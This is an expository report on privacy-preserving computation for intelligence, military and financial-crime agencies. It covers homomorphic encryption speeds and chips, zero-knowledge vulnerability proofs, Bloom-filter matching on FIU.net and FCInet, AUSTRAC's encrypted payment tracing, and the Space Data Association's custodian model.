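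| OpenSSL | Heartbleed | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

In all three cases, each multiplication took about 8 microseconds and 30 bytes of data, so a proof's running time and size depend almost entirely on its number of multiplications. An ordinary processor would run 1.3 million steps in roughly a millisecond. The OpenSSL proof therefore took about 100 million times as long as the run it described.

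A day and a half is still acceptable for a flaw that may take weeks to repair. The work was also a large advance over earlier efforts, which had handled programs of fewer than 1,200 basic instructions, or snippets of about 50 lines. The OpenSSL program had 340,000 instructions. The method was not fully automatic. For FFmpeg, the researchers had to separate by hand the steps that used the secret file from those that did not.

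The proofs also reveal to the verifier what kind of flaw it is and roughly how many steps are enough to trigger it. In the OpenSSL case, the verifier also learns that the flaw can expose a password and what types of instruction carry it out, but not that heartbeat messages are involved. An attacker might gain most from knowing that this version has a serious flaw to find.

An intelligence agency could use such a proof to warn an ally that software they both run is vulnerable, without revealing how to break into it. The ally could then stop using the software, but would need more information to repair it. When an analyst reports a flaw to a vendor, the proof mainly keeps the vendor from denying that the flaw exists, since the analyst must eventually reveal the flaw before anyone can fix it.

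All three flaws were public before the tests, so the results show that the proofs are possible, but not that any vendor or agency relies on them. Others have since proposed similar proofs. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone could show, without revealing a series of transactions, that it would drain money from a blockchain program. *VeriSBOM* (2026) describes how a vendor could prove that its product contains no component on an auditor's blacklist without publishing the product's list of components. These are separate lines of work, and neither shows that anyone has adopted SIEVE's own tools.

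### Why encrypted arithmetic is slow

Gentry's whole-number scheme hides one bit or digit in one large number. Modern schemes hide many numbers in a polynomial (an expression such as 3 + 2x + 5x²) with tens of thousands of terms. In the scheme Kun used, a single encrypted message can hold about 32,000 numbers. The server can add or multiply all of them in one operation, which reduces the work per number.

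But the encrypted messages are huge. One that holds 32,768 numbers consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. If every coefficient has 1,500 bits, the message takes up about 25 megabytes, more than 90 times the size of the unencrypted numbers.

The obvious way to multiply two polynomials is to multiply each coefficient of one by each coefficient of the other, which takes 4.3 billion multiplications if each polynomial has 65,536 coefficients. A faster method called the number-theoretic transform takes fewer than two million.

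It works even for polynomials with two coefficients. Suppose we multiply 3 + 2x by 5 + 4x, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The schemes stop polynomials from growing by replacing a high power of x, here x², with −1. The ordinary method gives 15 + 22x + 8x², which becomes 7 + 22x after the replacement and then 7 + 5x modulo 17.

The shortcut evaluates each polynomial at x = 4 and x = 13, the two numbers whose squares are −1 modulo 17, and multiplies the values at each point.

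| | x = 4 | x = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2x | 11 | 12 |
| 5 + 4x | 4 | 6 |
| Product modulo 17 | 10 | 4 |

The only polynomial with two coefficients that has the values 10 and 4 at these points is 7 + 5x. Long polynomials can be converted quickly from coefficients to values and back. A processor cannot handle a 1,500-bit coefficient in one piece, so it splits each coefficient into 25 or more smaller numbers and repeats the procedure for each.

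In the conversion, every result depends on every coefficient, so the chip keeps moving numbers from one side to the other. Multiplying two encrypted messages causes more traffic. Suppose the owner decrypts a message (a, b) by calculating b − a × s, where s is the secret key. The product of two such messages is

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The last term contains the square of the key, so the server needs helper keys to get back to a message that the ordinary key can open. These helper keys are themselves encrypted and very large. The server keeps fetching them from memory, and bootstrapping, which refreshes noisy results, requires many of them. Intel's *Accelerating Fully Homomorphic Encryption with an Open Source FPGA Library* attributes the high computing overhead of homomorphic encryption to large integers and the demand for memory bandwidth, the rate at which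 memory can deliver data. Faster arithmetic alone does not help if the processor is waiting for data.

### DPRIVE and its chips

DARPA's Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE) program paid for chips designed to accelerate computing on encrypted data. In 2021, DARPA chose teams led by Galois, Duality Technologies, SRI International and Intel. The three contracts whose value is known were worth between $11.5 million and $15 million each, according to MfgRobots' *DARPA Awards Contracts to Four Teams for ASIC Accelerators*.

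In Route Fifty's *DARPA picks teams to bring homomorphic encryption to life* (2021), Tom Rondeau, who managed the program, estimated the slowdown at about a millionfold, as Archer and Heiligman had a few years earlier. That is a hundredth of Launchbury's figure for PROCEED. DARPA's example of a millisecond's work taking weeks implies a larger, billionfold slowdown, but it may refer to a harder kind of calculation.

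Rondeau wanted a 100,000-fold gain in speed. This would reduce the slowdown of encrypted computation, relative to ordinary computation, from a million-fold to tenfold, which matches the goal that MfgRobots reports. The teams had 15 months to design the arithmetic and the connections to memory, and another 15 to complete the design and test it on image recognition. Successful designs would then go to a factory.

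Defense One's *DARPA Seeks Chips that Can Crunch Data Without Decrypting It* gives Rondeau's example of a coalition use. A partner nation's sensor spots a target, and American commanders must decide whether to fire on it. They need the partner's data but may not want the partner to understand what they do with it. With homomorphic encryption, computers could work out the firing solution in encrypted form and send only the answer to the battery. The example depends on who holds the keys, and Rondeau acknowledged that key management was an open problem that DPRIVE would not solve.

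Intel presented its chip, Heracles, in early 2026. It has 64 processing cores and 48 gigabytes of fast memory, and separate streams of instructions keep data moving while the cores calculate. Tom's Hardware reports that it performs encrypted operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel Xeon server processor. In a demonstration in which a voter checked an encrypted ballot, the chip took 14 microseconds and the Xeon 15 milliseconds, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take the chip 23 minutes and the Xeon 17 days.

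These figures compare two chips that are both computing on encrypted data, so they do not show how much slower Heracles is than ordinary computing. If the Xeon runs a million times slower on encrypted data than on unprotected data, Heracles would still be about 180 to 930 times slower than the Xeon on unprotected data, well short of DARPA's goal. This estimate is rough because the million-fold figure is old and an entire program may not speed up as much as its basic operations.

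Heracles is a research chip, and Intel has stated no plans to sell it. Several other companies are developing their own chips, including Niobium, which has signed a $6.9 million deal to have one made. None of these developments involves a military or intelligence agency adopting DPRIVE's hardware.

China is working on the same problem. 田 (2026), in *“长安链”攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术*, reports that the developers of ChainMaker, a Chinese blockchain system, have designed a chip that computes while it reads data from memory, which reduces data traffic. The developers say it is more than ten times as efficient as leading designs. Chinese banks are using related software to assess small companies for loans while the data stay encrypted.

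### The slowdown in 2026

Software has also become much faster on ordinary hardware. Kun timed several small models compiled with HEIR, including one that detects credit card fraud. The table compares two of them with Bel-0, a chatbot that the Belgian company Belfort released as a research preview on 30 November 2026.

| Task | Hardware for the encrypted version | Encrypted | Unprotected | Slowdown |
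|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | One processor thread | 2 seconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 4,000 |
| Recommender | One processor thread | 5 minutes | 10 milliseconds | 30,000 |
| Recommender | One graphics processor | 0.5 seconds | 10 milliseconds | 50 |
| Bel-0 | Eight graphics processors | 2 words a second | 140 words a second | 70 |

The comparisons make encryption look faster than it is in some respects. The fraud detector is so small that it needs no bootstrapping, the slowest part of the method. Its time also excludes network delays and creating and sending the keys. The 50-fold figure compares an encrypted calculation on a powerful graphics processor with an unencrypted one on an ordinary processor, so running both on the same hardware could show a larger gap. Kun got this result from colleagues, while the other HEIR times come from published examples that anyone can run.

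The speeds for Bel-0 come from Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED. It also reports that Bel-0 costs over 600 times as much to run as an ordinary chatbot. The increase in cost is much larger than the slowdown because Bel-0 uses eight expensive processors to serve one user at a time, whereas an ordinary chatbot serves many users on shared machines. The underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and well behind the best current ones. De Poorter's *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) describes Bel-0 as the first language model to run entirely on encrypted data, and more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

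De Poorter, who heads Belfort, also writes that only the user holds the key, but in the public preview all users share one secret key. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, the company has also published the information needed to generate that key, so anyone who intercepts a message can read it. Belfort chose a shared key because each key requires about 45 gigabytes of helper keys on the server. It says that testers have already used the system with their own keys.

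Bel-0 accepts at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, in a question. It also gives users no proof that the server ran the right model, so a dishonest server could return an encrypted answer from a different model without the user knowing. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle provide that assurance, but it would add a second large slowdown to the one from computing on encrypted data.

DARPA examined graphics processors before DPRIVE and found them inadequate, yet they produced the smallest slowdowns in the table. They have improved greatly since then, partly because the AI industry also needs fast memory. An agency can now rent suitable hardware for encrypted computation without waiting for a special chip, but it will still pay hundreds of times the normal price to run a sizable model.

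At these speeds, homomorphic encryption is practical for small, important calculations, but an analyst cannot yet use it to search millions of documents with a good language model. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs such as sorting or summarising records overnight. The company lists NATO among the organisations it works with, but does not describe the work.

### Training a model together

Running a trained model on one secret question is easier than training a new one on several parties' secret data, because training passes over the data many times. For example, two navies might want a model that recognises submarines by sound. The model would learn more from both navies' recordings than from either's alone, but sharing the recordings would reveal where each navy has been listening and how good its sensors are.

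DARPA's Cooperative Secure Learning (CSL) program addressed cases of this kind. It was led by Josh Baron, who had run Brandeis in its last years. According to DOT&E's *CSL* (2023), a synopsis from the Pentagon's operational testing office, the program aimed to build working prototypes that protect the parties' data, their existing models and the models' outputs. The possible methods included multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy.

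Differential privacy is on the list because a finished model can reveal information about its training data. If the model recognises one rare submarine unusually well, a partner may infer that the other navy has recorded it. Adding noise during training makes such inferences less reliable, but also makes the model worse at recognising the rare submarines that the navies care about most.

The synopsis dates from April 2023 and covers CSL's aims. It names no contractors, and no agency that was to take over the prototypes.

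## Experiments between allied governments

PRIME only simulated a coalition, and the Navy trials located sailors from only one country. The clearest cases of governments matching real secret records across borders come from investigations of money laundering and tax crime. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the data needed to detect such crimes is often spread across many organisations, which can't link it because of privacy constraints on large-scale matching.

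### A network of financial intelligence units

Each EU member state has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and passes the serious ones to investigators. Suppose the Dutch unit has a report about a customer named Castillo and wants to know whether any other unit has one. If it sends the name to all of them, it reveals to 26 other countries that Castillo is under suspicion, even though most of the units have no record of that name.

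The units exchange information over FIU.net, a network that several of them started in 2002. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) reports that the units of all 27 member states use it, along with Norway's unit and the police agency Europol. A rebuilt version went live on 3 February 2025, and the units of Iceland and Liechtenstein were due to join.

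Much of the traffic on FIU.net is ordinary confidential correspondence. Units use the network to work on joint case files and to forward banks' reports that concern another country. It also has a matching tool, ma3tch, that lets a unit find out in real time whether another unit already has information on a person.

FIU.net is in operational use. When AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, issued common templates for exchanges between units in July 2026, it described FIU.net as the secure network the units already use. This is much stronger evidence than a pilot or a vendor's advertisement, but it concerns the whole network rather than ma3tch specifically. The Commission's announcement of the 2025 upgrade, as Global Government Fintech quotes it, gives no figure for how often analysts use ma3tch.

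### How a filter answers the question

A tool of the same name runs on FCInet, a separate network for tax investigators. *The Standard of Foreseeable Relevance in Privacy Enhanced Tax Information Exchange* (Huiskers-Stoop, Hasen Nezhad Nisi and colleagues, 2025) describes that version in detail, but FIU.net's settings may differ.

The sending agency chooses whom to include and standardizes their details, for instance by removing accents from names and writing all birth dates the same way. A *hash function*, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of random-looking digits, then converts each name and birth date into a code. The software shortens this code and hashes it again to produce several numbers. Each number marks a position in a long row of zeros, and the software creates the filter by changing the digits at those positions to ones.

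Suppose the Spanish unit makes a 20-position filter from three names, each of which marks three positions. The Dutch unit receives the filter and runs its own names through the same functions.

| Name | Whose list | Positions | Result of the Dutch check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Spanish | 3, 8, 17 | |
| Brandt | Spanish | 5, 8, 12 | |
| Castillo | Both | 2, 12, 19 | Hit |
| Fischer | Dutch | 4, 8, 19 | No hit, because position 4 is zero |
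| Grant | Dutch | 3, 5, 19 | False hit |

The filter has ones at positions 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 17 and 19. All of Castillo's positions contain ones, so the Dutch unit learns that Spain probably has a record of Castillo. Grant's positions also contain ones, but they come from three different Spanish names, so Grant is a false hit. Seven of the 20 positions are ones, so the chance of a false hit for a name that isn't on the Spanish list is about (7/20)³, or 4 percent.

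A longer filter makes false hits rarer. Huiskers-Stoop and colleagues give the example of a filter with three records and an accuracy of 99 percent, which needs 29 positions. This matches the standard formula for a Bloom filter, a data structure that programmers have used since the 1970s:

positions = n × ln(1/p) / (ln 2)²,

where n is the number of records and p the chance of a false hit. With n = 3 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 28.8. At one false hit in 10,000, each record needs about 19 positions, so a filter for 100,000 people takes up only about 240 kilobytes.

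A hit helps the recipient decide whether a formal request is worth making, but doesn't entitle it to any information. On FCInet, the recipient first asks the sender to verify that both agencies mean the same person. If the sender confirms it, the recipient can file a formal request for the underlying records, and the sender decides under its own law whether to answer.

### What the recipient could do with a filter

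Ma3tch falls well short of the strict definition of private set intersection, under which the parties learn nothing except what their lists have in common. *fintracer and friends* (2023), a post by a former employee of Australia's financial intelligence unit, nevertheless lists it among private set intersection algorithms.

In the watch-list example, the TSA and the airline each held their own secret, so neither could test a name without the other's help. With a ma3tch filter, the sender keeps no such secret from the recipient. The software mixes an extra value, called a salt, into the hashes to stop outsiders from using a filter, but the recipient's software must apply the same salt for names to match.

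The recipient can therefore test as many names as it likes. Suppose a tax authority receives a filter made from 5,000 of its own residents and checks it against its register of 17 million people. If the filter wrongly matches one name in 10,000, the authority would get the 5,000 real names and about 1,700 false ones. An ordinary computer could do this in minutes. The sender knows the recipient can check the filter, but not which checks produced hits.

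FCInet's rules and software offer some protection. Recipients can check filters only inside the network, and the sender can withdraw or replace a filter. These measures restrain a partner that follows the rules, or whose staff cannot get around the software's controls. No participant is known to have tried to reconstruct a list.

Huiskers-Stoop and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse the double hashing to recover the names. This is true in that the row of ones and zeros contains no names, but a recipient who can guess names does not need to reverse the hashing. Their study draws on guidance and training from FCInet and is mainly a legal analysis, so it is better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how it would withstand an attack.

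A stronger design could keep the filter but add a secret key to the hashing. The sender would apply its key to each name the recipient wanted to test, without the sender seeing the name, as the airline did in the searchable encryption example. The sender could then count the tests and stop at an agreed limit. However, its computers would have to take part in every check, whereas a recipient can use a ma3tch filter without further help.

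### Whose names do false hits expose?

False hits also affect privacy. Suppose the Dutch unit checks 100,000 names, of which 100 are on the Spanish list.

| Chance of a false hit | Real hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 1,000 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 10 | 91 percent |

With the less accurate filter, a hit is only weak evidence that someone is on the Spanish list, which protects the people who are. But if the Dutch unit asks Spain to verify every hit, it gives Spain the names of about 1,000 people on whom Spain may have no record. The more accurate filter avoids most of these requests, but it also removes most of the doubt about who is on Spain's list.

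Huiskers-Stoop and colleagues favour the highest possible accuracy. In their example, 10,000 checks with a false-hit rate of one in 10,000 produce 20 hits, one of them false. The proportion is this low only because 19 of the people checked are on both lists. If the recipient found the same 19 people by checking a million records, it would also get about 100 false hits, and five in six hits would be wrong. A match can also be wrong because two people share a name and birth date, which no filter can detect. A person at the sending agency therefore has to confirm each hit before anyone acts on it.

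Like private set intersection, the tool can also miss people whose names are misspelled, although standardising the data removes some of the differences.

### Are the filters personal data?

European data protection law covers pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names but someone could still work out who the people are. It does not cover anonymous data, so agencies could exchange filters with few legal restrictions if the filters were anonymous.

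Lawyers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the filters are anonymous. Balboni and Macenaite argued in 2013 that they were, because a determined intruder probably could not identify anyone from them. Geelhoed and Hoving of the University of Groningen replied in 2021 that an outsider might learn nothing from a stolen filter, but FCInet's partners all share the algorithms, and the system exists so that they can recognise people.

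Huiskers-Stoop and colleagues side with Geelhoed and Hoving and treat the data as pseudonymous once the sender has confirmed a hit. Their reasoning is sound but awkward to apply, because an agency has to decide how to handle a filter before sending it, when it cannot know which people will later produce hits. The safe course is to treat every name in the filter as personal data from the start.

### Why the network left Europol

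FIU.net's most serious legal trouble concerned its operator, Europol, which had taken over the network in 2016. The group that advised on FIU.net considered building it into SIENA, Europol's messaging system. According to the Europol Cooperation Board's *Activity Report 2019-2020* (2020), the group asked the board for its opinion in July 2018 and received a reply in September 2019. The board brings together national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data.

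Meanwhile, the EDPS examined Europol's part in the network and decided in December 2019 that Europol had no legal authority to run FIU.net. By law, Europol may process data only on certain kinds of people, chiefly suspects, convicted criminals and others connected with a crime. A customer reported by a bank for an unusual transfer may be none of these. The units could lawfully hold data on such a customer, but Europol could not process it for them.

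The EDPS allowed time for the network to move to another host. In *Opinion 5/2020* (July 2020), it welcomed the European Commission's plan to develop FIU.net and find a way of managing it that complied with data protection law. The Commission has hosted the network since 2021, and Europol still uses it.

The European Union's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024) requires the Commission to hand over management of FIU.net to AMLA by 10 July 2027. Transparency International EU, in *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026), expects AMLA to be fully operational in 2028. AMLA will also be able to connect financial intelligence units from outside the EU.

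Better cryptography would not have settled the dispute. Even if the ma3tch filters had revealed nothing to Europol, Europol would still have been running a network that carried case files and bank reports containing names. Encrypting those files so that Europol could not read them might have strengthened its case, but its lawyers would then have had to argue that storing and forwarding unreadable data was not processing. European law defines processing broadly enough to make that difficult.

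The network survived because the decision concerned Europol's authority and did not affect the units' own right to exchange data, and because another EU body could take over. If one of the member states had run the network, they might not have agreed on a replacement.

### Tax investigators compare their suspects

FCInet is a government-built network that links tax and financial crime agencies in different countries. It has no central database. Each agency keeps its data on its own computers and chooses what to send. The Forum of Heads of Tax Crime Investigation, which meets under the auspices of the OECD, started FCInet.

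One group of users is the J5, an alliance of tax enforcement agencies from Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of its first priorities was better platforms for sharing information (J5, 2020). Hans van der Vlist, who headed the Dutch agency, said that FCInet's matching system "will help us" against international tax crime (J5, 2019). His use of the future tense suggests that matching was only beginning.

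Technology Decisions' *Multinational tax alliance targets cryptocurrencies* reports that alliance members had made hundreds of data exchanges through FCInet. The network can carry other messages as well as filters, so the figure does not show how many matches the members ran or how many cases came from those matches.

Treaties already allowed the agencies to exchange tax information. Most follow an OECD model, which permits an exchange only if the information is "foreseeably relevant" to the other country's taxes. The rule is meant to prevent fishing expeditions, in which one country asks for data on many people in the hope of finding something.

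Before tools like ma3tch existed, an agency could judge whether a suspect was relevant to another country only from its own files, which might show, for example, that a Dutch suspect had a Canadian bank account. With a filter, the Dutch agency can include suspects who have no visible link to Canada and let the Canadian agency find any connection. Huiskers-Stoop and colleagues conclude that this is lawful, mainly because the people in the filter are already under investigation.

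That argument does not apply to every filter. According to the same study, agencies can include people who are not, or not yet, suspects. If an agency put everyone with a foreign bank account in a filter, its partner would be searching a large population for possible offenders, which is close to what the rule forbids. The network's protocol bars agencies from selecting people by characteristics such as religion or skin colour, but each agency chooses its own data, and the Leiden group could not rule out indirect discrimination.

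National laws add conditions. Huiskers-Stoop and colleagues compared eleven countries and found that most followed the OECD standard, but the countries differed on what the recipient may do with the data. Some allow its use only for tax, while others also allow it in criminal cases, sometimes only with the sender's permission. In Italy, the Guardia di Finanza is both tax authority and criminal investigator, so the distinction is hard to maintain. In rare cases, a country must notify the taxpayer before it sends anything, which could warn a suspect.

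Much of this legal analysis was written after the system was created. The J5 was promoting FCInet by 2019, but the Groningen study of its legal basis dates from 2021 and the Leiden study, done for the Dutch finance ministry, dates from 2025. The agencies could proceed without a new treaty because they treated a filter as a form of exchange that existing treaties allowed.

### Australia's search through encrypted accounts

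Australia has tried a more advanced method, but only domestically. Its financial intelligence unit, AUSTRAC, wanted to follow money from bank to bank without collecting every customer's transactions. Its existing procedure required a formal request each time the money reached another institution, so launderers could slow the tracing by moving money through many institutions.

Lynch (2020) reports in *Australia unveils world-first "privacy preserving" fintel encryption project* that AUSTRAC had been exploring encrypted queries for more than four years. A government grant of A$28.4 million paid for the Alerting Project, which was due to continue for another three years. AUSTRAC hoped to use encrypted queries to search more than 100 million accounts, but the project was still in its "discovery" phase.

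Its core technology was FinTracer, an algorithm developed by Michael Brand. According to *fintracer and friends*, the algorithm starts from known suspicious accounts and explores the network of payments step by step, using ElGamal homomorphic encryption.

In a simple example of such a search, AUSTRAC gives every account a tag, 1 for a suspect and 0 for everyone else, and encrypts the tags so that the banks cannot tell them apart. For each past payment, the banks then pass the payer's encrypted tag to the recipient. An account's new tag is the sum of the tags it receives, so any tag other than 0 means that the account received money from a suspect.

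Suppose AUSTRAC's secret key is 3. It publishes 2³, which is 8. To encrypt a tag t, it picks a random number r and writes down two numbers, 2^r and 2^t × 8^r, both modulo 23. Anyone can add two encrypted tags by multiplying their first numbers together and their second numbers together. Accounts A and B are at one bank, and C and D are at another.

| Account | Paid by | Encrypted tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
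| A | | 4, 13 | 1 |
| B | | 16, 2 | 0 |
| C | A and B | 18, 3 | 1 |
| D | B | 6, 9 | 0 |

The second bank gets C's tag by multiplying A's numbers by B's. To decrypt it, AUSTRAC cubes the first number, 18, which gives 13 modulo 23. The second number, 3, is 2 × 13 modulo 23, so the result is 2, or 2¹, and the tag is 1. For D, the bank multiplies B's numbers by a fresh encryption of 0, so that nobody can see that the two tags are related. Neither bank learns that A is a suspect.

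ElGamal used in this way can add encrypted numbers but not multiply them. Following payments requires only addition, so the search avoids the growing noise and the bootstrapping that make fully homomorphic encryption slow.

AUSTRAC can follow the money further by repeating the process, but the number of accounts can grow quickly. If each account pays 20 others, four steps may reach 160,000 accounts, most of them belonging to shops, landlords and other innocent recipients. AUSTRAC therefore needs to ask a narrower question, such as which accounts received money from one suspect and passed it on to another. It planned to search for predefined patterns and then send the banks formal notices to obtain the customers' details.

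*fintracer and friends* reports that the algorithm was publicly released in 2023, about when the grant was due to end. The following year the Fintel Alliance, a partnership of AUSTRAC, banks and police, first used what it calls a Collaborative Analytics Hub. iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub* reports that the hub's first project looked for money laundering across Australia's four largest banks, and that the alliance was planning an expanded hub. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance year in review* calls the hub a central function of the partnership.

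The hub shows that AUSTRAC and the banks found a lasting way to analyse their data together, but it is weaker evidence for FinTracer, because banks can also pool data for analysis without computing on it while it is encrypted. Lynch wrote that the method could in theory extend to banks and intelligence units abroad. This would be harder than using it within Australia, because a foreign unit would have to let AUSTRAC run an encrypted query on the records of banks in its country without knowing whom the query concerned.

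### Real data, legal authority and money

| | Data | Legal authority | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIU.net | Real, between countries | The units had it, but Europol did not | In regular use, moving to AMLA |
| FCInet | Real, between countries | Existing tax treaties, with detailed analysis later | A working network, with few public figures on matching |
| AUSTRAC's project | Meant for real accounts in one country | Formal notices to banks for follow-up | Algorithm public, operational use unconfirmed |

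FIU.net has the most secure future, because EU law makes AMLA responsible for maintaining and developing it. The matching tool benefits even if analysts use the network mainly for other things. AUSTRAC's project depended on a grant for specific research, and the agency could continue its wider work with the banks whether or not the encryption was ready.

The two systems that cross borders use the simplest methods. Hashed filters are much weaker than the protocols that DARPA and IARPA paid for, but their users need less protection from each other. A Spanish unit that sends a filter to the Netherlands could lawfully send many of the names themselves. It uses the filter to avoid sending names that the Dutch do not need. If a Dutch analyst reconstructed part of the list, Spain could complain to a partner bound by the same data protection law.

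The two navies could not accept that risk. A navy that received the other's exercise plan as a filter could test all 5,600 possible entries in a fraction of a second. With a false-hit rate of one in 10,000, it would recover the whole plan, probably with no errors.

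## Why few of these systems entered regular use

FIU.net is in regular use, but no public source shows an intelligence agency or a military coalition using a system from PROCEED, SPAR, Brandeis or HECTOR in its everyday work.

### What secrecy hides

An agency that could search an ally's database without revealing its questions would have good reason to keep that ability secret, and its contractors may be required to. In a recent case study for America's DataHub, a consortium that funds research on federal statistics, Stealth Software Technologies needed to persuade partners who thought the technology was too new. It would have had to go through DARPA's public release process to tell them about a prototype from an earlier project with the Department of War.

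Most hints of classified use come from companies that sell the technology. According to the company profile in the World Economic Forum's *We need a new information-sharing paradigm. Here's why*, Enveil's core technology came from inside the National Security Agency and has been "implemented at scale in the most sensitive of environments". Pirk's developers made a similar claim about their own software, but neither account names a user.

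The lack of public reports of use is good evidence of low use among civilian agencies, which usually publish what they do. It is fair evidence for coalitions, because several governments would have to install compatible software, train their officers and agree on rules, and some of this would probably show up in contracts or training material. It is poor evidence for any single intelligence service, which could use these systems to search databases secretly for decades.

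### Three hours or a tenth of a second

The most obvious explanation is that the systems were slow. *Privacy-Preserved Data Sharing for Evidence-Based Policy Decisions*, a study from the Bipartisan Policy Center think tank, describes a test that measured the speed of a Jana prototype on real records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Different agencies there held records on homelessness, mental health care, deaths, family interventions and jail. The researchers asked four questions that required matching people across these records, such as what share of people serving a jail sentence had received publicly funded mental health care.

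Researchers ran the same questions on Jana, using its secret-sharing protocol, and on FIDES, a system from a Department of Homeland Security program that decrypted the data only inside an enclave on an Intel processor. Both gave the same answers as ordinary analysis. With nearly 200,000 records, Jana took almost three hours and FIDES took a tenth of a second.

That makes the enclave about 100,000 times faster, although Federal Computer Week reported a factor of 10,000, perhaps for different queries. Erin Dalton, a county official, told the magazine that the technologies "might have a way to go" if staff needed the data quickly for a decision, but held great promise for jobs that could run overnight.

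A three-hour query can run overnight, but the county's five datasets held more than 2 million records, ten times as many as in the timed runs. If Jana's running time grew in proportion to the number of pairs it had to compare, a query on all five datasets would take about twelve days.

Slowness was probably not the main obstacle for intelligence agencies and coalitions. Fully homomorphic encryption made computation 100 trillion times slower in 2009, but less than 100 times slower for some small models by 2026. Companies such as Apple began using it during that time, but no similar rise is visible among agencies or coalitions.

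Slowness alone may not explain why few of these systems entered regular use, because some were fast enough years ago. ESPADA answered typical simple searches in about a second in 2015, and the satellite protocol took 90 seconds. Neither is known to have entered regular use.

Some methods were too slow for regular use. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, studied secure computation for the Census Bureau. Its report, *Secure Computation for Business Data* (2020), concluded that fully homomorphic encryption was unlikely to be useful for any of the bureau's work in the foreseeable future. General-purpose multiparty computation required heavy computing resources, but for some tasks, including tables of totals and private set intersection, researchers had versions that could handle billions of inputs.

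### The custodian that satellite operators chose

Satellite operators used a contract, rather than encrypted computation, to solve the problem that became PROCEED's best-known application. In 2009 a group of them founded the Space Data Association, a non-profit based on the Isle of Man. According to Space Daily, its data centre began work in July 2010 for three founding members, Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES. At that time, DARPA was just instructing its first teams of cryptographers.

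Members of the Space Data Association send it their satellites' orbits, planned manoeuvres and control-room contact details. The association's computers convert everything to a common format, add data from sensors and public catalogues, and look for close approaches. The association's *Who are the SDA* (2026) says that an alert discloses only the minimum necessary for safety.

Members had several reasons to hesitate. The Space Data Association's *Data Sharing* (2024) lists the fear that competitors would misuse the data, and the fear that the data would expose an operator's own negligence and put its licence at risk. The association's answer is a binding agreement under Isle of Man law:

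- Members may use the data only for listed purposes, and flight safety is always one of them.
- Nobody may pass the data on, or build something else from them, without the owner's consent.
- A member that breaks the agreement deliberately faces unlimited financial liability.
- An injured member can sue the offender directly, although the two have no contract with each other.

The association wrote that nobody had alleged misuse as of May 2024. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the claim comes from the association itself and a careful thief would leave no evidence to prompt a complaint.

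A human custodian can also catch mistakes that a protocol might miss. Chan (2024) explains in *Space Data Association* that staff independently verify each member's data when it joins and once a year after that, partly to make sure that all members use the same systems for positions and times. GPS clocks, for example, run 18 seconds ahead of civil time, and a satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 kilometres a second. A member that mixed up the two clocks would place its satellite 135 kilometres from its true position. A protocol could test for this error only if its designers had thought of it.

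The custodian is faster too. Chan, who chairs the association, counted 32 participants in June 2024, with 287 satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator, and 445 in lower orbits. These 732 satellites form about 268,000 pairs. At 90 seconds a pair, the protocol would need nine months to check them all once, while unprotected software that takes a few milliseconds a pair would need less than an hour. (Narrowing the list first with rough public data would risk missing an encounter that those data got wrong.)

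Members of the Space Data Association trust the association and its contract more than any one company. The association announced in *SDA Selects GMV to Deliver Next Generation Safety of Spaceflight System* (2025) that the technology company GMV had won a competition to build a new system. GMV succeeded COMSPOC, which had run the old system for more than a decade, and was operating the new one by June 2026.

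The arrangement has limits. Chan's figures covered 51 percent of active geostationary satellites, but the 445 satellites in lower orbits were a small share of the thousands there. Military operators may join, and *Association of satellite operators joins program for space safety* (Tomkins, 2014) reported that the association agreed in 2014 to exchange data with the US military. A state that keeps its satellites' orbits secret has no reason to give them to a company. The threat of a lawsuit on the Isle of Man would also do little to deter a navy.

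Operators outside the association can turn to another custodian, the US government. *Advancing Concepts for Global SSA Coordination* (2025) describes its free collision-warning service, which began with a group of test users in September 2024 and was due to open to all operators in January 2026. ShareSat, the European attempt to provide such warnings using multiparty computation, was still in development in 2026, sixteen years after the association's data centre opened.

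### Markings, guards and locked rooms

Armed forces mostly rely on older tools, such as releasability markings. Another is the guard, a machine that links two networks with different levels of secrecy, inspects each message and passes only the kinds its rules allow. It might, for example, send an ally a ship's position and the time but remove the field that names the sensor. Coalitions also build shared networks for information that every member may see, such as the one US Indo-Pacific Command was preparing for its partners.

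Officials know how to approve these tools, but every tool works by releasing the information a partner may have and withholding the rest. None can compare two secrets that neither side will release. Myers (2017) points out that the military designed its information security to impede sharing rather than to help it. When the tools fall short, partners usually forgo the collaboration. MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that collaboration on sensitive data either carries significant risks or does not take place at all.

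The county test showed that an enclave can compare two secrets almost instantly. JASON nevertheless advised the Census Bureau against Intel's version, which had been vulnerable to known attacks throughout its history. Before owners send data to an enclave, the chip gives them a signed statement identifying the program the enclave is running. Some attacks let a forger produce these statements, so an owner might send secrets to a fake enclave. Even a sound enclave can leak information to an observer through how long the program takes or which parts of memory it reads.

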